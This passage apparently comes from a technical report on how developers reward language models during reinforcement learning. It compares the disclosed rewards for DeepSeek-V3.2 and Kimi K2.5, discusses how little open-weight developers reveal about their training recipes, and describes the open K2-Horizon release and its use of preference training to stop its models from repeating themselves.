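None of the developers' reports discussed here describes a released model trained with a perplexity or self-confidence reward. The rewards listed for DeepSeek-V3.2 are the outcome check, the length penalty, the language term and a learned judge for general tasks. Those listed for Kimi K2.5 are an outcome check, the token budget, learned judges and several scores for visual tasks.

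Such rewards could still be in use elsewhere. In a discussion that covers Qwen3.5, GLM, Kimi K2, OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade, Pardinas and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often don't fully disclose their training recipes. For closed models, a published effort setting or token count doesn't reveal the recipe either.

More open releases would let outsiders test one change at a time. With *K2-Horizon* (2026), the Institute of Foundation Models released six models of up to 375 billion parameters, along with checkpoints from every training stage, training logs and the reinforcement learning code. According to the logs, reinforcement learning for the largest model took 4.7 days, so repeating it with a different length reward would be expensive but possible. The developers also used another way to remove useless length. Long training on multi-step tasks had made the smaller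 models prone to repeating themselves, so after fine-tuning, the developers briefly applied preference training on examples of the models' own loops.
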